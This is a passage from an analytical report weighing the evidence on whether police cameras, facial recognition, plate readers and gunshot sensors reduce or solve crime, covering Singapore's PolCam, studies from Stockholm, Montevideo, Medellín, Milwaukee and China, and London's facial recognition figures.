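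Many other things differ between these countries. American civilians own more guns than the country has people, while Japan bans almost all private handguns and Singapore can execute someone for firing a gun during a crime. Incomes, drug markets, the age of the population and police numbers differ too. With four countries and dozens of differences, no calculation can separate the effect of cameras from the rest.

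Following one country over time removes some of these differences but introduces others. The American murder rate per 100,000 people was 5.0 in 2019, 6.6 in 2020 and 4.1 in 2025. Police were adding plate readers throughout, both while murder rose and while it fell. The 2025 rate equals the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936, previously recorded in 1955 and 1956, when police had no camera networks.

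Crime figures for individual cities are also hard to interpret. According to *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (Lopez and Boxerman, 2026), a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, the homicide rate was 60 percent lower in Baltimore in 2025 than in 2019 and 42 percent higher in Milwaukee. Both cities have police cameras. Lopez and Boxerman warn that their figures are not evidence that any policy succeeded or failed.

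The share of crimes that police solve is a more direct measure of how much cameras help detectives. The FBI counts a crime as "cleared" when police arrest someone, or when they identify the offender but cannot make an arrest, for example because the offender has died. American police cleared 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 percent of property crimes in 2025, compared with 45.5 and 17.2 percent in 2019. The FBI changed its reporting system between those years, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large improvement during the years when plate readers spread fastest.

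### What PolCam has solved

Singapore's government relies on a count of the cases PolCam has helped solve. On 13 November 2026 Shanmugam said the count had passed 10,000 (AsiaOne, 2026). It was over 4,900 by December 2020, when nearly 90,000 cameras were in place (Mothership, 2021), and around 7,500 at the end of February 2024 (Tay, 2024).

| Period | Cases added | Cases a year | Cameras assumed | Cases a year per 100 cameras |
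|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2024 | 2,600 | 820 | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| February 2024 to November 2026 | 2,500 | 920 | 95,000 | 1.0 |
| Whole period since April 2012 | 10,000 | 685 | 100,000 | 0.7 |

The last row is too low, because the police did not have 100,000 cameras in the early years. The other rows depend on the official counts being accurate, but officials give them as "over" or "around" a round number, and this rounding affects the rates. *The Polices Eyes on the Ground* (Dass, 2022) reports a count of more than 6,000 for September 2022, and splitting the first period at that date gives rates of 0.7 and 1.1.

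PolCam helps solve roughly one case a year for every 100 cameras, though a camera in a busy town centre will help solve far more than one on a quiet staircase. The total of about 920 cases a year is equal to about 4 percent of the 20,857 physical crimes Singapore recorded in 2025, a category that excludes scams.

The police do not say what "helped solve" means. A case may count even if a neighbour had already named the burglar before officers watched the footage. The cameras clearly mattered in some cases. In October 2022 a man snatched a 76-year-old woman's bag at a housing block in Clementi, and she could describe neither him nor the exact place. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Vigilant Guardians, Safer Streets* (2024), officers found the theft on camera and arrested a man two hours after the emergency call. When he denied everything, they used other footage to find the bag in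 a rubbish bin. Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 cases relied on footage in this way.

The count of solved cases also leaves out any crimes the cameras deter. Nor does it include missing people found with the cameras, though police have used PolCam for this. So the real benefit could be larger or smaller than the count suggests.

To show that cameras deter crime, the government cites falls in particular crimes. Its favourite example is harassment by loan sharks, unlicensed moneylenders who splash paint on debtors' doors or otherwise damage their homes. According to Tay, police received more than 7,600 reports of such damage in 2012 and fewer than 1,200 in 2023, a fall of about 84 percent. *Vigilant Guardians, Safer Streets* gives almost the same fall, 83.6 percent, but measures it from 2015. If both are right, there were about 7,300 reports in 2015, so harassment hardly changed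 in PolCam's first three years. But *PolCam*, an earlier article by the Singapore Police Force, reported that harassment and housebreaking together had already fallen 56.8 percent by 2015, without giving the starting year. The police probably measured the 83.6 percent fall from a year before 2015.

Loan-shark damage fell by a large amount whichever starting year is used, and cameras at lift lobbies are a plausible cause, since the offender has to come to the debtor's door. But police were also arresting loan-shark syndicates. Loan sharks can also threaten debtors by phone, and the official figure, which covers only property damage, would not include those threats. A switch to phone threats would be displacement, meaning crime that moves to another place or type instead of being prevented.

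The police also report that housebreaking in housing estates fell by 50 percent between 2015 and 2023. The American burglary rate fell by 48 percent over the same years, although most American neighbourhoods had nothing like PolCam, so it is hard to credit cameras with more than a small part of Singapore's fall. The evidence is stronger for the estates' multi-storey car parks, where vehicle theft fell by 80.9 percent while the American rate of vehicle theft rose by 46 percent. Better locks and engine immobilisers may explain some of Singapore's fall, but of all the police's claims, this one best fits the research from other countries.

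Total physical crime in Singapore rose from 19,343 cases in 2021 to 20,857 in 2025 as the PolCam network grew, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Crime Brief 2025*. The rate per person fell slightly because the population grew faster. Much of this crime happens out of view of PolCam cameras. Shop theft made up a fifth of cases, and more than half of the molestation cases involved someone the victim knew.

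The police and the Ministry of Home Affairs cite no controlled evaluation of PolCam, and it is unclear whether anyone has done one. The early rollout would have suited one well, because the police added cameras block by block, and a researcher with crime reports for each block could have compared blocks that had cameras with blocks still waiting. Such comparisons are getting harder because police now typically install cameras in every new public housing precinct within a year or so of completion, as Shanmugam told Parliament in *POLCAM installations for plantation village and Grove precincts at Tengah* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). The planned doubling of the network, which will extend it to more private estates, offers another chance if the police release the data.

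Hong Kong's government makes a similar claim for SmartView, its public camera programme. In *Crime rate drops 5.9% in 2025* (2026), it reported that various street crimes fell by between 3.1 and 71.8 percent after the cameras were installed. It gave no comparison with streets without cameras, and crime fell across the whole city in 2025.

### Forty years of camera studies

In a meta-analysis published in 2019, a group of criminologists combined 40 years of camera evaluations, averaging the results and giving more weight to the more precise studies. The studies compared the change in crime after cameras were installed with the change over the same period in an area without new cameras. For example, if crime fell from 100 cases to 80 in the camera area and from 100 to 92 in the other, the first area would presumably also have had 92 cases without the cameras. The cameras would therefore be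 credited with the drop from 92 to 80, a 13 percent reduction.

The review found a similar average effect, roughly 13 percent. Cameras worked best in car parks, where crime fell by about 37 percent, compared with about 12 percent in residential areas. Vehicle and property crime each fell by about 14 percent, and drug crime by about 20 percent. The review found no clear effect on violence, which matters for the trade-off because fear of violence is the reason most people would accept being watched.

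Cameras reduced crime more when staff watched the footage live and could send an officer ("active" monitoring) than when a system only stored it for later ("passive" monitoring). They also reduced it more when combined with other measures, such as better lighting. This makes the average effect of cameras harder to interpret, since part of it came from those other measures. The reviewers recommended cameras particularly for vehicle and property crime, and not on their own.

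The bigger weakness is that police choose where cameras go. They often choose places where crime has just risen, and crime tends to fall back after an unusually bad year even without intervention. In May 2026 a Singaporean member of Parliament asked for PolCams in private estates in Nee Soon South because of recent break-ins there. Shanmugam's reply, *Plans for PolCam installations within landed estates in Nee Soon South* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), indicates that the police choose sites on operational grounds. If burglary dropped after the police put cameras in such an estate, a before-and-after comparison would probably overstate the cameras' effect. A comparison area helps only if it had a similarly bad year.

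### Stockholm, Montevideo and Medellín

In *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Mikael Priks (2015) studied a case where this problem hardly arose. Stockholm's subway had no station cameras before 2006 and had them in all 100 stations by the end of 2008. The transit authority wanted passengers to feel safer and was not reacting to a rise in crime. The order of installation depended partly on how long each permit took, which varied from 48 to 184 days. Priks found that busy, high-crime stations did not systematically get cameras earlier than quiet ones.

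Priks used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places that got a measure with the change in places that did not. The basic calculation subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (crime after − crime before, at stations with new cameras) − (crime after − crime before, at stations still waiting)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that happened across the whole subway, such as a quiet July. The method assumes that, without cameras, crime would have changed by the same amount in both groups of stations. Nobody can check that directly, but Priks found that crime had not already begun to change in the months before installation.

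Across the whole Stockholm subway, cameras made no detectable difference to crime. At 17 stations in the city centre, however, crime fell immediately by about 25 percent, or 34 fewer crimes a year at an average station, and stayed lower. Pickpocketing fell by a fifth or slightly more, while drug offences and assaults did not change. Robbery seems to have fallen by about 60 percent, but the central stations had only 271 robberies in six years, and the effect disappears in another version of the calculation. Priks suggests that the effect varies by type of crime because professional thieves notice the warning signs, while people in a drunken fight do not.

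The 25 percent estimate gives every central station equal weight, however many people use it. When Priks gave busier stations more weight, which comes closer to measuring the risk to an average passenger, the estimated effect halved and was only weakly significant.

About 15 percent of the prevented crimes seem to have moved to bus stops and pavements just outside the stations, where there were no cameras. That estimate is also uncertain because it is based on few incidents, and the true displacement could be larger. According to Swedish police, gangs that travel between countries do much of the pickpocketing, and a gang that left for another part of the city, or for Copenhagen, would not appear in Priks's figures. If only the displacement next to stations is counted, the cameras prevented about 500 crimes a year at a cost of about $1 million, or $2,000 each, and most of that money was spent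 on stations where the cameras had no measurable effect.

Montevideo's cameras were monitored much more actively. Uruguay's interior ministry began installing them in 2013, and more than a hundred staff in a control room could follow a suspect on screen and send a patrol, which took about five minutes to arrive. *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2018) compares stretches of street with and without cameras, using the locations of 273,700 offences reported between 2012 and 2014. By the end of that period, 277 of the city's 10,868 stretches had cameras.

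In Montevideo, crime fell by 19 percent on streets with cameras compared with streets that got them later, and by 30 percent compared with the rest of the city. The fall was in theft and robbery. Assault and domestic violence, which mostly happen indoors, did not change. This suggests that the cameras caused the fall, because a general improvement in the city would probably have reduced indoor violence as well.

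Munyo and Rossi worried that cameras might also have affected nearby streets, which would distort a comparison within the city. They therefore compared Montevideo with places outside the capital, and found that theft and robbery fell by about 20 percent in districts with cameras and by about 18 percent in districts without. They interpret the fall in districts without cameras as a benefit that spread from the others, but it is surprisingly large for a spillover. In those years the government was also raising police pay, hiring and training officers, and working with the New York police. If these reforms helped the capital more than other places, they could explain part of both falls.

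The ministry also sent constant patrols to the areas with cameras, so Munyo and Rossi say that their results describe cameras and patrols together. Their cost estimate, $830 per crime prevented, looks too low. They assume that the whole programme, including police staff, cost $350,000. Even if the cameras were free, that would be less than $3,500 for each of the more than one hundred control room employees.

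*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* studies a programme in Medellín, Colombia, that placed cameras in a nearly random way, so that streets with and without them were comparable. Reported crime fell, by 24 percent near each camera according to Munyo and Rossi, who cite an earlier version of the study. Arrests did not rise, and the later version reports that they fell. The programme added no staff to watch the cameras, and prosecutors could not use the footage, so the cameras seem to have reduced crime by deterring offenders rather than by putting them in prison.

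The result is encouraging for a government that wants cheap deterrence. But thieves in Medellín may have avoided the cameras because they thought somebody was watching. If they learned otherwise, the effect might fade, and a study covering the first few years would miss that. The result also weakens the case for collecting so much footage, since a visible camera that stored nothing might deter just as well until people found out.

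The Medellín study found neither displacement nor any benefit to neighbouring streets, whereas the Stockholm study found 15 percent displacement and benefits seemed to spread in Montevideo. Displacement is hard to detect because crimes that leave one street can scatter thinly over a whole city. Munyo and Rossi cite the criminologists Weisburd and Green, who argued in 1995 that the usual study designs are biased towards finding none. Displacement seems rarely to cancel the whole effect of cameras on theft, but researchers who checked only neighbouring streets may have missed some displacement.

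### Milwaukee and the problem of recorded crime

Cameras in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, appeared to increase crime. The police had put them at busy, high-crime junctions, mainly to help investigations. Robin, Peterson and Lawrence, researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, matched each junction with camera-free ones that had been about as likely to get a camera, based on their measured characteristics. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how crime changed in the two groups. Crime was falling across the city, but the junctions with cameras had more recorded crimes after installation than the matched ones.

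Robin and colleagues think this probably happened because camera operators saw incidents that nobody would otherwise have reported. That is plausible, because a fight that ends before anyone calls the police becomes a recorded crime only if an officer sees it. But the data cannot rule out other explanations. The police may have chosen junctions where they expected crime to rise for reasons the matching did not capture, or the cameras may have failed to deter anyone.

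The Milwaukee study also found only limited evidence that the cameras helped police clear more cases. This is the most relevant result in the field studies for investigations, and it casts doubt on how much the case counts from Singapore can show. Police in Milwaukee could presumably also list cases that footage had helped solve, yet the share of crimes solved hardly changed compared with similar junctions. PolCam is much denser, and the police who run it may be better at using footage, so the Milwaukee result does not show that PolCam's cases would have been solved anyway, only that a list of solved cases cannot rule that out.

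The Milwaukee findings also affect how to read the other studies, since nearly all of them count crimes that the police recorded. If cameras make people more willing to report a theft, because they expect the police to have pictures, then the true fall in crime is larger than the recorded one. Munyo and Rossi make this argument and treat their estimate of a 20 percent fall as a minimum. The recorded fall could instead be too large if police with cameras lose interest in complaints that have no footage. Counts of murders and car thefts are less affected, because someone nearly always reports these crimes.

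### Cameras in Chinese cities

The other studies here each cover a few hundred cameras or one city. The only one about surveillance on a national scale, *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), studied Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019, the years of the Sharp Eyes programme, and found that crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks. The difference was larger for crimes that happen in public view, as one would expect if cameras caused it.

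A plain comparison of Chinese cities would be misleading. A city with rising crime may buy more cameras, which would make cameras look useless or even harmful. A rich city may buy more cameras and also have better policing and more jobs, which would make cameras look more effective than they are. Ma and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many cameras a city gets but is assumed to affect crime in no other way. Their instrument is the presence of local camera manufacturers before the big installations. A city with its own camera industry will probably buy more cameras for reasons unrelated to its crime rate, perhaps because they are cheaper there or because officials want to support a local employer.

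In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in crime trends by the difference in cameras installed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cities with camera makers installed ten more cameras per 1,000 residents than other cities, and that crime there fell by five percentage points more. If the cameras caused the whole difference, each extra camera per 1,000 residents reduced crime by half a point. But if two of the five points had another cause that was also more common in cities with camera makers, the true effect would be 0.3 points, and the method would still give 0.5.

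So the argument depends on whether cities with camera makers also have other characteristics that reduce crime, and they probably do. Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest Chinese camera companies, are based in Hangzhou, and Shenzhen is another centre of the industry. Both are rich coastal cities that attract educated workers. Comparing changes over time can remove permanent differences, such as Hangzhou always having been richer than an inland city, but it cannot remove differences in how fast cities were changing unless the researchers measure and adjust for them.

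Mobile payment is the rival explanation that fits best. Between 2014 and 2019, Chinese shoppers largely stopped carrying cash and paid by phone instead. Alipay, one of the two main services, is also based in Hangzhou. Pickpockets and street robbers had less to steal in cities that switched early, and pickpocketing is a crime in public view. Mobile payment would therefore also lead to a larger fall in visible crime, so that fall is weaker evidence for cameras than it first seems. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the result holds without Hangzhou and Shenzhen, or whether crimes that do not involve cash, such as bicycle theft, also fell.

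Cameras probably do reduce crime in China, but the size of the estimated effect is doubtful. Studies in Stockholm, Montevideo and Medellín, all of which used different methods, also found reductions, and it would be odd if cameras deterred thieves in those cities but not in China. The Chinese result also suggests that ordinary residents gain some safety from a camera network that the party can use against its critics.

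Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373 and call this highly cost-effective. A 2024 draft of the study, Feng, Ma and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, gave $5,922. Both figures are well above Priks's $2,000 for Stockholm, although wages are lower in China and cameras are cheap there. One likely reason is that a city's first cameras go to the places with the most crime, and later ones cover quieter streets. Montevideo's cameras covered less than 3 percent of its street segments. A government that plans to double an already dense network, as Singapore does, should expect each new camera to prevent less crime than the early ones did.

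Whether $6,373 is good value also depends on the crime. It would be cheap for preventing a stabbing but expensive for preventing the theft of a phone, and cameras mostly prevent theft. Priks acknowledges that the $2,000 figure assumes that intrusion on privacy has no cost. That may be close to true for a few signposted cameras on a subway platform. It is a much bigger assumption for a network that can follow a person across a city, and a calculation that leaves out lost freedom cannot show that the trade was worth making.

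Chinese crime data may also be unreliable. Local police and officials have long had reasons to report low crime, because their superiors judge them on it. Officers have sometimes avoided opening a case until they had solved it, which keeps down the number of recorded unsolved crimes. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security began a reform to stop police from refusing to register cases. Changes in definitions also affect the figures. In 1992 the authorities raised the value of stolen goods at which a theft counted as a criminal case, and recorded crime dropped by about a third in a year.

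The study's comparison between cities would still work if every city hid the same share of its crime throughout the period. It could mislead if cities with many cameras changed their reporting differently from the others. Officials who had spent heavily on cameras might have wanted figures that justified the expense, which would exaggerate the cameras' effect. Alternatively, footage might have made it harder for police to turn victims away, as in the Milwaukee explanation, which would hide part of the effect. Hospital records of stab wounds or a survey asking residents whether they had been robbed would be better evidence, because police chiefs' promotions don't depend on them.

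## Studies of facial recognition, plate readers and other automated police tools

Footage from an ordinary camera is useful to police only if someone watches it. Software does much of that work by searching recorded or live footage for a particular face or number plate. Researchers have tested automated tools less often than ordinary cameras, with mixed results. Fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft a little, while gunshot sensors did not reduce shootings in Chicago. Live facial recognition in London leads to hundreds of arrests a year, but nobody has shown how much crime those arrests prevent.

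### From recording to searching

Search software lets an officer start with a person and find where and when cameras recorded them, instead of starting with a place and time and looking through the footage for the person. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says in *Police use of facial recognition* that finding a suspect might take two weeks or more by traditional methods and a few hours with the software, but it offers this as an illustration and cites no study.

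Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers. Developers train it so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares each new face with every face on a watchlist, such as people wanted on arrest warrants, and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

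With a higher threshold, a facial recognition system produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, for example because they are looking down or the watchlist photo is old. Some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the London system at that setting in 2023, the system identified 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist.

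A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If the chance of wrongly matching a passer-by with any one photo is *q*, and the list has *N* photos, the chance of a false alert for that passer-by is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is close to *Nq* when *Nq* is small. With a *q* of one in 100 million and a list of 10,000 photos, about one passer-by in 10,000 would set off a false alert. Doubling the list would roughly double the false alerts, even with the same software.

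Police also run searches on old images. British forces did this 252,798 times in 2024, according to POST. Plate readers check each passing car against a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles, and also store the scans so that officers can later look up where a car has been. Newer software does not need a face or a plate. Police across the United States have searched Flock's cameras for people by description, such as "person on skateboard", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*.

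### Hits, arrests and crimes prevented

A hit is a match between what a camera recorded and a police list, and it often does not lead to an arrest. A prevented crime is one that would have happened without the tool. Police and manufacturers often report the number of hits or arrests when the public wants to know how the tools affect crime.

In Mesa, Arizona, in 2008 and 2009, researchers randomly divided 117 stretches of road that car thieves often used into three groups. A specialist police unit patrolled 45 with plate readers on its cars and another 45 while checking plates by hand, and the remaining 27 got normal patrols. The readers produced more hits than the manual checks but did not deter theft, according to *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*. Car theft did fall in the weeks afterwards on the roads where officers had checked plates by hand, according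 to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

In a 2010 trial in northern Virginia, patrols with plate readers went to 15 of 30 car-theft hot spots, chosen at random, and had no detectable effect on theft either. Largely because of these two experiments, CrimeSolutions' *License Plate Recognition Technology*, an entry in a US Justice Department database, rates the method "Ineffective". The Virginia trial involved just four officers, each for 30 working days, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Both trials also tested readers on patrol cars, which scan far fewer vehicles than a fixed network does.

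### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures on its facial recognition alerts, errors and arrests. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the system sent 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct. The table compares that year with a later pilot in Croydon, south London, which used cameras on lampposts instead of vans, and a trial by the British Transport Police, who cover the railways.

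| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3 |
| Met, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 4 |
| British Transport Police trial, London, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Met's false alerts were 0.0003 percent of faces scanned and about 0.5 percent of alerts. The second percentage is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert, and it was 87.5 percent in 2020, according to South West Londoner. Wanted people are also much more common on London streets than the plotters in the earlier base-rate calculation, with roughly one correct alert for every 1,500 faces. A more recent Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts from more than three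 million faces in a year and over 2,100 arrests in total.

These figures do not include wanted people who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. Nobody knows how many there were, and only a test with volunteers can estimate the number.

More than half of the correct alerts (1,105) did not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British group that campaigns against police use of the technology, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists can also include people such as registered sex offenders, whose compliance with court conditions officers want to check. One such check in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Other such checks will have found nothing wrong.

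Most of the arrests seem to have been sound. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people arrested were charged or cautioned, and that over a quarter of the year's arrests involved violence against women and girls. But the number of crimes these arrests prevented depends on when police would have found the suspects without the cameras. If they would have found a suspect two weeks later, the cameras prevented only the crimes that person would have committed in those two weeks. If the suspect had been in hiding for years, the benefit could be much greater.

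The Met also reported that crime in the pilot area fell 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier. It made an arrest every 35 minutes on average while the cameras were on, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. With 173 arrests, the cameras must have run for about 100 hours in six months, or around 2 percent of the time. They could still have deterred some people who did not know when they were on, but they probably did not cause most of the fall. A comparison with similar parts of London would help show their effect. The Met had not released its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England*.

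*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway trial scanned slightly more faces than the Croydon pilot, cost £320,000 and led to no arrests. The technology was accurate in both places, with one false alert each. The difference in results probably came from who was on the watchlists, who passed the cameras, and how many officers were waiting nearby. A force that buys the cameras therefore cannot assume it will get Croydon's results.

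### Error rates across groups

Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Police stopped six of the ten and arrested none. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the racial disparity, even with so few cases. If half the people who passed the cameras had been Black, a far higher share than in any London borough, the chance of eight or more out of ten would still be only about 5 percent.

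Facial recognition software may be worse at telling Black faces apart. The watchlist could also contribute to false matches of Black people, because a false match usually pairs two people who look alike. If Black people are over-represented on the list, an innocent Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

Other systems make many more mistakes. In 2025 tests of one that British police use, Black women had the highest false match rate, at 9.9 percent, according to a summary by the criminal justice writer Russell Webster. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best algorithms had false match rates below 0.5 percent for every group, though the rates were still slightly higher for non-white faces, according to the University of Reading. These percentages are not directly comparable with London's,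 because the tests used different images, lists and thresholds. A force searching old footage may choose a low threshold, since a detective can sift the suggested matches before anyone approaches a suspect.

Raising the threshold would reduce false matches for every group, but the system would miss more wanted people. Police can choose the threshold themselves. British guidance tells forces to keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", but no law sets the threshold, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. Whether a false match leads to a wrongful arrest depends on what officers do with the result.

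### Facial recognition in American cities

American police mostly use facial recognition to identify people in images from crimes. The largest study of its effect on crime, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses a form of difference-in-differences that relies on cities adopting the technology in different years. Felony violence and homicide fell in cities that adopted facial recognition, relative to other cities. Racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow.

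If this finding is right, it matters a great deal because ordinary cameras have little or no effect on violence. Detectives who identify violent offenders sooner could plausibly prevent further attacks. The study also reports tests in which crime trends in adopting cities did not differ from those in other cities before adoption.

The falls were larger in cities that adopted the technology earlier, though, which is a reason for caution. The study interprets this as a benefit that grows over time, but early software was much worse than today's, so early adopters may have gained little at first. These cities may also have had ambitious, well-funded police forces that bought other equipment and hired analysts, and the comparison would attribute any effect of those changes to facial recognition. The year a city acquired the software is also a poor guide to how often its detectives used it.

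An earlier study, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), compared 1,136 cities in 2016, adjusting for how likely each city was to use facial recognition given its characteristics. Cities whose police used the technology had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, and so a wider racial gap. The difference was mainly in arrests of adults.

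The two studies could both be right. The study of 268 cities looked at disparities in arrests for violent offences, where officers usually have less discretion than they do over minor ones. The gap could have widened in arrests for drugs or disorder without appearing in its results. The studies also cover different cities and use different methods. The other study uses data from a single year, so it cannot establish whether the gap widened after police adopted the software or was already wider in the cities that chose it. The 268-city study is stronger on that point because it follows cities over time.

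Thaddeus Johnson and Natasha Johnson, who worked on the 2022 study, have since argued in an article excerpted by beSpacific that the real problem is how police use the technology. That would explain why the effect on disparities varied, but it is still a hypothesis because neither study measured how officers used the technology's results.

### Fixed plate readers

The best evidence on fixed plate readers is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, academic criminologists and former police officers. They describe it in City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Flock Safety supplied the records of when its cameras went live but did not fund the research, according to the company's *Independent Study* (2026).

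Mourtgos and Adams compared crime reports from 216 police agencies that switched on their first cameras in different months with those from about 1,800 agencies of similar size. (Reason reports 3,108 comparison jurisdictions, perhaps from a different stage of the analysis.) In the year after the cameras were switched on, vehicle theft was about 11 percent lower than expected from the comparison. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that the difference was not due to a general drop in crime.

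The share of vehicle thefts that police solved rose by about 16 percent, from a very low level, but the rise began some months before the cameras were on. Mourtgos and Adams think it began early because police departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. The same push could account for some of the fall in theft. Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but they typically found the ones they recovered about six hours sooner.

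Flock reports that the fall was concentrated in places that had the most vehicle theft beforehand, and concludes that cameras help most where the problem is worst. But some of these places may have bought cameras after an unusually bad year, and theft would probably have fallen there anyway. Displacement could also exaggerate the effect. If thieves moved to a neighbouring town in the comparison group, theft would fall in the towns with cameras and rise in the group they are compared with.

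Still, an 11 percent reduction is believable. It is slightly less than the 14 percent average effect of ordinary cameras on vehicle crime, so it is unclear what plate readers add. Reason argues that their defenders need to show a benefit beyond that of ordinary cameras. The study also cannot separate the effect of checking for stolen cars in real time from the effect of storing everyone else's journeys. A reader that deleted every scan without a match might deter car thieves just as well, and would intrude much less. Researchers could test this by studying Flock's cut in its standard storage period from 30 days to seven.

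There is less evidence that plate readers solve other crimes. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most fixed cameras, according to Reason, but the improvement could have been due to chance once researchers accounted for differences between cases. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a study of fixed readers in several large police agencies, which should provide more evidence.

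Flock Safety's own claims are much larger. Its *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) estimates that the company's technology is used to solve over 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the study with two academics overseeing it, one of whom later questioned how it was done, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

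Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) makes a different claim, that the company's technology assisted in 20 percent of the cases police cleared in the places that use it. Flock surveyed its police customers, and 307 agencies estimated what share of their solved cases involved its technology. The company used FBI data to give more weight to agencies that clear more crimes, then applied the result to all its customers. The FBI data make the weights more accurate, but the percentages are still customers' guesses about a product they chose to buy. As with PolCam's count, some "assisted" cases may be ones police would have solved anyway.

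Flock's two claims are also inconsistent. The company says its customers' areas have just over 40 percent of the country's crime, so 20 percent of cleared cases there would be about 8 percent of cleared cases nationally. American police clear only about a fifth of reported violent and property crimes, so Flock's share would be roughly 2 percent of reported crime, compared with the 10 percent it claimed two years earlier.

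The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* says the cameras helped police clear 244 cases and recover 154 stolen vehicles between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, at a cost of about $75,000 a year. That would be a bargain if the cameras were essential to most of those cases, but the page does not say how many were. It also notes that some or all of its answers came from Flock.

### Gunshot sensors and traffic cameras

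Gunshot detection systems use microphones across a neighbourhood to detect and locate gunfire, so that police can respond even if nobody calls them. Chicago installed one called ShotSpotter in eleven phases between 2012 and 2018, covering about 60 percent of the city by the end. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared police districts that had the sensors with a mix of districts that did not yet have them, weighted to match the first group's earlier trends in gun violence.

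Chicago police recovered about 11 percent more guns in districts with gunshot sensors, or about 172 extra guns. Fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other gun crimes and calls about gunfire did not change significantly. Non-fatal shootings rose by an estimated 3.4 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of about 10 percent, so a large reduction is unlikely. One weakness is that the area with sensors had about 80 percent of the city's shootings by the end, which left few similar districts for comparison. Studies in Cincinnati and Winston-Salem found large falls in gun violence, but most studies have had results similar to Chicago's.

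Chicago's coverage cost between $8.8 million and $12.3 million a year at the advertised price. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against the system, announced in February 2024 that the city would end it. Recovering guns has some value, but residents who accept microphones on their streets presumably hope for fewer shootings.

The only result so far from Singapore's automated traffic cameras is a count of violations detected. The cameras read number plates and use video analysis to detect offences such as running a red light, making an illegal U-turn or crossing double white lines. They detected over 67,000 violations between April 2025 and February 2026, or about 200 a day, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Key insights from the Traffic Violation Enforcement Camera trial and implementation plans* (2026). The police have since deployed nine cameras and plan to add more.

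The ministry's reply gives no figures for crashes, injuries or false detections. It also leaves out whether drivers broke the rules less often as the trial went on. A large count of violations could mean that the cameras are good at catching offenders, or that they deter few of them. The police could find out by comparing violations per 1,000 vehicles at each site in the first and last months, and crashes there with those at similar junctions without cameras. Traffic enforcement is one of the easier areas to test this way, because the police can move these cameras between junctions and could choose the order at random.

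## Reviews of secret data collection against terrorism

Researchers could study plate readers and gunshot sensors because police switched them on in different places at different times. Outside researchers cannot study secret data collection this way because intelligence agencies do not publish what they collect or which cases it solves. The evidence comes from reviewers with security clearance, who can read the files. American reviewers found that bulk phone records did almost nothing to stop terrorism, but that Section 702, which starts from chosen foreign targets, had helped stop several plots. A British reviewer, however, found bulk collection valuable.

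### What a cleared reviewer can establish

A reviewer with access to the files can reconstruct a case that an agency calls a success, which is a much better check than reading the press release. The files should show when investigators first heard of the suspect, where the lead came from, and whether the police already had the suspect's name.

Judging what would have happened without the programme is harder. Camera studies can compare streets with and without cameras, but a reviewer of a secret programme has only the documents and the opinions of investigators, who know how the case ended.

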